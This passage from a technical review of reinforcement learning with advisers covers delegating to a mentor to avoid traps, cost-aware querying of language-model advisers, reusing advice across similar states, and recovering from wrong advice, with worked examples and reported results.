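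Larger problems of this kind are harder to solve than those with an ordinary cost limit. The calculation again uses expected visit counts, but it must also ensure that the person's intention influences neither the switch nor the actions in autonomous mode. These conditions contain products of unknowns, so the problem is no longer a linear program. Bareinboim and colleagues solved a small simulated problem approximately. With δ = 0.1, the reward was only slightly above the autonomous machine's, and with δ = 0.9 it was close to that of a machine that could always consult the person.

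A handover can also fail. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) compares the expected future cost under human and machine control, accounting for the effort of switching and the probability that an override succeeds. If taking over would reduce the expected cost by 6 but works only half the time, a person should attempt it only if the effort adds less than 3.

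### Traps and delegation

An agent that doesn't know the action values can usually learn them by trying each action. This fails if some actions lead to a trap, a state from which the agent can never recover its losses. Suppose an agent faces two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to no reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Whichever door the agent picks, it gets no reward in one of the two possible cases, and it learns which door was better only after it can no longer use the information.

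*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that most learning guarantees assume either that there are no traps or that the task is divided into episodes, which lets the agent restart after a fatal mistake. Delegation is an alternative for an agent that cannot restart. At any step, the agent can let an adviser act in its place.

Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, asks how good this adviser has to be. She multiplies values by 1−γ, which turns them into averages per step, and expands them for γ close to 1:

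V(s) = V_0(s) + V_1(s)(1−γ) + …

V_0 is the best long-run average reward, and V_1 reflects temporary gains and losses. Entering a trap lowers V_0. Wasting a step does not, although it may lower the next term. An adviser is "sane" if it meets two conditions in every state:

- it never takes an action that lowers V_0;
- it gives a probability above some ε to at least one action that is also best according to V_1.

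A sane adviser can therefore be quite bad at the task. It might idle 90% of the time, as long as it sometimes takes the right action and never enters a trap. Fixing its advice in every state would make the agent idle just as often.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment, each of which also specifies how the adviser would behave. It then proceeds as follows:

- At regular intervals, it draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and works out the best actions under it.
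- It executes such an action if, under every hypothesis it still considers possible, the adviser might take that action too.
- Otherwise it generally delegates the step, and uses the adviser's choice as evidence about which hypothesis is true.
- It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold δ.

In the two-door example, the adviser would never go left under one hypothesis and would never go right under the other. Neither door passes the test, so the agent delegates. The adviser goes through the safe door, and this single choice shows which hypothesis is true.

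Kosoy proves that the agent's average reward per step falls short of the best possible by an amount of order (1−γ)^(1/4), so halving the shortfall takes an effective horizon 16 times as long. An earlier result of hers had a faster rate but required the optimal action to be the adviser's most likely choice. The proof also limits the number of delegations, to about 6,060 with 10 hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. In the proof, this δ corresponds to an effective horizon of 100 million steps, so the agent acts alone almost all the time.

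Kosoy herself considers the assumptions unrealistic for human advisers, because the adviser must already be able to avoid every catastrophe. The agent would not help against dangers that people do not know how to avoid. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) adds that updating beliefs over the hypotheses is computationally intractable without strong assumptions.

Some structure of this kind is unavoidable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that wants to maximise its chance of never causing a catastrophe. Small risks add up quickly: a 1% risk in each of 500 rounds leaves less than a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe. They prove that in general an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class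 that an agent could learn if there were no catastrophic risk, both the rate of asking and the loss relative to the mentor can fall to zero.

### Buying an answer and acting on it

A language model can give advice at every step, but each call takes time and money, and the answer may be wrong. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* uses one test to decide whether to query the model and another to decide whether to follow its answer.

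Before a call, the controller predicts the possible answers and works out what the agent would do after each. Suppose the agent prefers a1 and expects the model to recommend a1 with probability 0.7 and a2 with probability 0.3. If the agent would reject a2, no answer can change its action and the call is worth 0, however unsure the agent is about the values. If it would accept a2 and gain 2, the call is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The controller makes the call only if this estimate, minus a margin β for its own error, is at least the price of the call.

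To act on an answer, the agent needs a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the value of each action. It executes the advised action a only if

L(s,a) ≥ max_b U(s,b) − ε

and only if it also estimates a to be at least as good as its own choice. If all the bounds are correct, the executed action is at most ε worse than the best one.

Suppose ε is 2, the bounds for a1 are 9 and 11, and those for a2 are −12 and −8. Advice to take a1 passes, because 9 is at least 11 − 2. If the bounds for a1 were 4 and 16, the same advice would fail, even though a1 would still certainly be better than a2. The maximum includes the advised action's own upper bound, so the test rejects any action whose bounds are more than ε apart. This applies to many actions early in learning, when advice is most useful.

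The experiments used two navigation tasks in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, with language models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters as advisers. The table shows average returns over 20 runs with the smaller model, and the total number of calls in 60 episodes.

| Method | Return, GoToObj | Calls | Return, GoToLocal | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always ask | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
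| Ask when uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| Value-of-advice gate | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

Asking at every step was worse than never asking, because the model's mistakes kept overriding the improving agent's choices. The gate improved the return on GoToObj with about 2% as many calls as asking at every step. On GoToLocal it made no significant difference, though the controller still requested 59 answers.

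The gain on GoToObj seems to come from making few calls rather than from timing them well. With the number of calls matched, the gate beat random timing in only one of four comparisons and never significantly beat a schedule that made all the calls early. In a longer run, the gate's advantage over never asking was no longer significant by episode 500.

The test for acting on advice accepted about 65% of correct answers and 47% of deliberately corrupted ones. When half of all answers were corrupted, switching the test off raised the average return slightly, because the test had also blocked so much good advice. Losing that advice may be acceptable where a wrong action does serious harm, but nothing in these tasks was dangerous.

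The paper's guarantee for the buying rule also does not cover the version that worked. The margin β that the theorem requires was 2.14, larger than any estimated value of a call, so a controller using it never asked for advice. The version that worked used a margin of about 0.002, fitted to data. The rule also evaluates one call at a time, without accounting for the value of saving a call for later.

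### Extending advice to similar states

Advice is more useful if the agent can reuse it. In continuous problems, the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so it needs a rule for which other states the advice covers. In effect, the rule expands C around each state where the adviser gave advice.

The two-state example shows the risk of extending advice to other states. The best advice in s1 is to take a2, but if the agent treats s2 as a similar state and takes a2 there too, it receives −10.

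*A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (2021) sorts states into clusters and reuses advice within a cluster. Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, object that the clusters can be too coarse. In one robot task, the earlier method had only four clusters for all possible camera images. Their own method compares states through a neural network:

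- Before training, the network learns to predict a teacher's actions from the last 16 states. Its internal summary of those states, a list of numbers, then serves as a code for the situation.
- The agent stores each piece of advice with the code of the situation in which it received it.
- When no fresh advice is available, it looks for stored codes whose similarity to the current one exceeds a threshold, between 0.95 and 0.995 depending on the task, and keeps the five closest.
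- If there are only a few possible actions, the five pieces of advice vote. If actions are continuous, the agent averages them.
- It discards the result if the five disagree too much. Otherwise it follows the result with a probability that starts at 80% and declines over training.

The check for disagreement matters most when averaging advice. For example, averaging advice to steer left around an obstacle with advice to steer right sends the agent straight into it.

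Liang and Cruz tested the method on two balancing tasks and on a simulated four-legged robot, with and without full information about its speed. The adviser was a trained program that gave advice half the time. On the first balancing task, the agent reused advice 18 times on average when it could do so only in identical states, 6,032 times with clusters, and 28,025 times with one version of the new method. When the agent had full information about the robot's speed, clusters produced more reuse than the new method, but there were only two clusters, so the amount of reuse is little indication of whether the advice fitted.

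The new method learned faster than the others early in training. Part of this advantage may come from the network, which had already learned from the teacher's actions. Later in training, averaged advice reduced the reward on the second balancing task. On the robot, setting the similarity threshold too low kept the agent from settling on a good policy. The method was also sensitive to an adviser who was wrong 10% of the time, since similar codes show that the advice fits the situation but not that it was right.

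People can instead specify how far their advice extends. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) describes states by facts such as "oxygen is low" or "a diver is to the left". In the submarine game Seaquest, an expert who recommends going up can add that only the low oxygen matters, so the advice applies whenever oxygen is low, wherever the divers are. In *SynAct* (2026), language-model agents similarly apply an expert's rule only when their current failure matches the error pattern the rule addresses.

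### The ladder rule in Kangaroo

Golivand and colleagues also found that a plausible general rule can harm learning. In the video game Kangaroo, a kangaroo climbs ladders to reach its young. In a version without enemies, the agent learned a nearly optimal policy by itself. The researchers then added the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up", and raised the estimated value of going up on ladders to make the agent prefer it. Learning became much worse, and the agent climbed down ladders to climb up them again.

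For example, suppose γ = 0.99 and the method always makes the value of climbing up the ladder 0.1 higher than that of any other action there. If every ladder position has the same value x, climbing down one step to another position is worth 0.99x, so x = 0.99x + 0.1, which gives x = 10. An agent at the top that expects 5 from continuing to the goal will then step back onto the ladder, although climbing earns no reward.

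The inflated values caused the harm, not the rule's choice of action. If the environment had executed "up" on every ladder, the advised Bellman equation would have included only actual rewards, and the agent would have had no incentive to return to the ladder.

The measured effect is less clear than the description. Golivand and colleagues checked the learned policies against three rules written by a language model. The agent satisfied all three without advice, with the ladder rule alone, and with reward shaping alone, but only two with the ladder rule and reward shaping together.

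Advice on request worked better. After each round of training, the agent asked the expert about the state where its policy was closest to random, up to a fixed number of questions. In Blocks World, where the task is to stack all the blocks into one tower, five questions led to higher and more stable rewards than no advice. In Kangaroo with a monkey as an enemy, the agent satisfied one of four rules without advice, three when the expert recommended actions on request, and all four when the expert also named the facts that mattered.

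The Blocks World comparison shows that advice helped, but not that asking for it was better than receiving the same advice at the start. The BabyAI results also give reason for caution about asking wherever the agent is uncertain, since that method made hundreds of calls and did no better than an agent without advice. A policy may be close to random only because several actions are equally good.

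### When the advice turns out to be wrong

An agent that discovers a mistake in its advice can drop the advice, rely on it less over time, or check each answer before using it.

In *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues let advice influence only which untried actions the agent explores first. The final policy is based only on what the agent has learned about the environment. In a grid world with a penalty for stepping on nails, even advice to visit every nail did not stop the agent from eventually finding the best policy. The proof that the agent will find this policy covers only environments without randomness, and it relies on the agent trying every action it can reach, so it does not apply where there are traps. Agents given detailed advice performed well sooner than an agent without advice, but took longer to reach the best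 policy.

The evidence for gradually reducing how often an agent follows advice comes from *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which compares two agents that store the same partly incorrect advice. The agent that always followed the advice could not learn to solve the task, while the one that followed it with a declining probability learned from the correct advice and overcame the incorrect advice.

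The probability of following advice has to decay at a rate that suits the advice's quality. If the advice in s2 is to take a2, the agent should go to s2 only once it follows that advice less than 45% of the time. Starting from 80%, the probability takes about 57 episodes to fall that far if it decays by 1% per episode, and about 575 if it decays by 0.1%. Liang and Cruz chose a slower decay than earlier work so that the agent could use its advice for longer, and they suggest faster decay as one remedy for the later harm.

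Checking each answer suits an adviser who is sometimes right for reasons the agent cannot see. In the coin example, the agent would lose 9 per episode forever if it dropped a perfect expert's advice or let it decay to nothing, because it cannot learn from experience to predict the next toss. The agent should keep a record of how often the expert is right. It can then follow the advice, reverse it or stop asking for it, but if it stops asking, it will not notice when the expert improves.

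No single method of consulting an expert works everywhere. In *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026) compared several methods that consult an existing controller (the expert) during learning, and deliberately made the controller worse in different ways. One method chooses between the agent's action and the expert's by their estimated values. With a very good expert, it did worse than learning without any expert. Methods that add a limited correction to the expert's action failed when the expert was far from optimal, because the correction could not be large enough. Methods that start with stored expert experience collapsed when the expert performed worse in use than it had when that experience was collected. Berthelot and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a method according to how good the expert is, how the task ends, and what kind of error the expert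 is likely to make.
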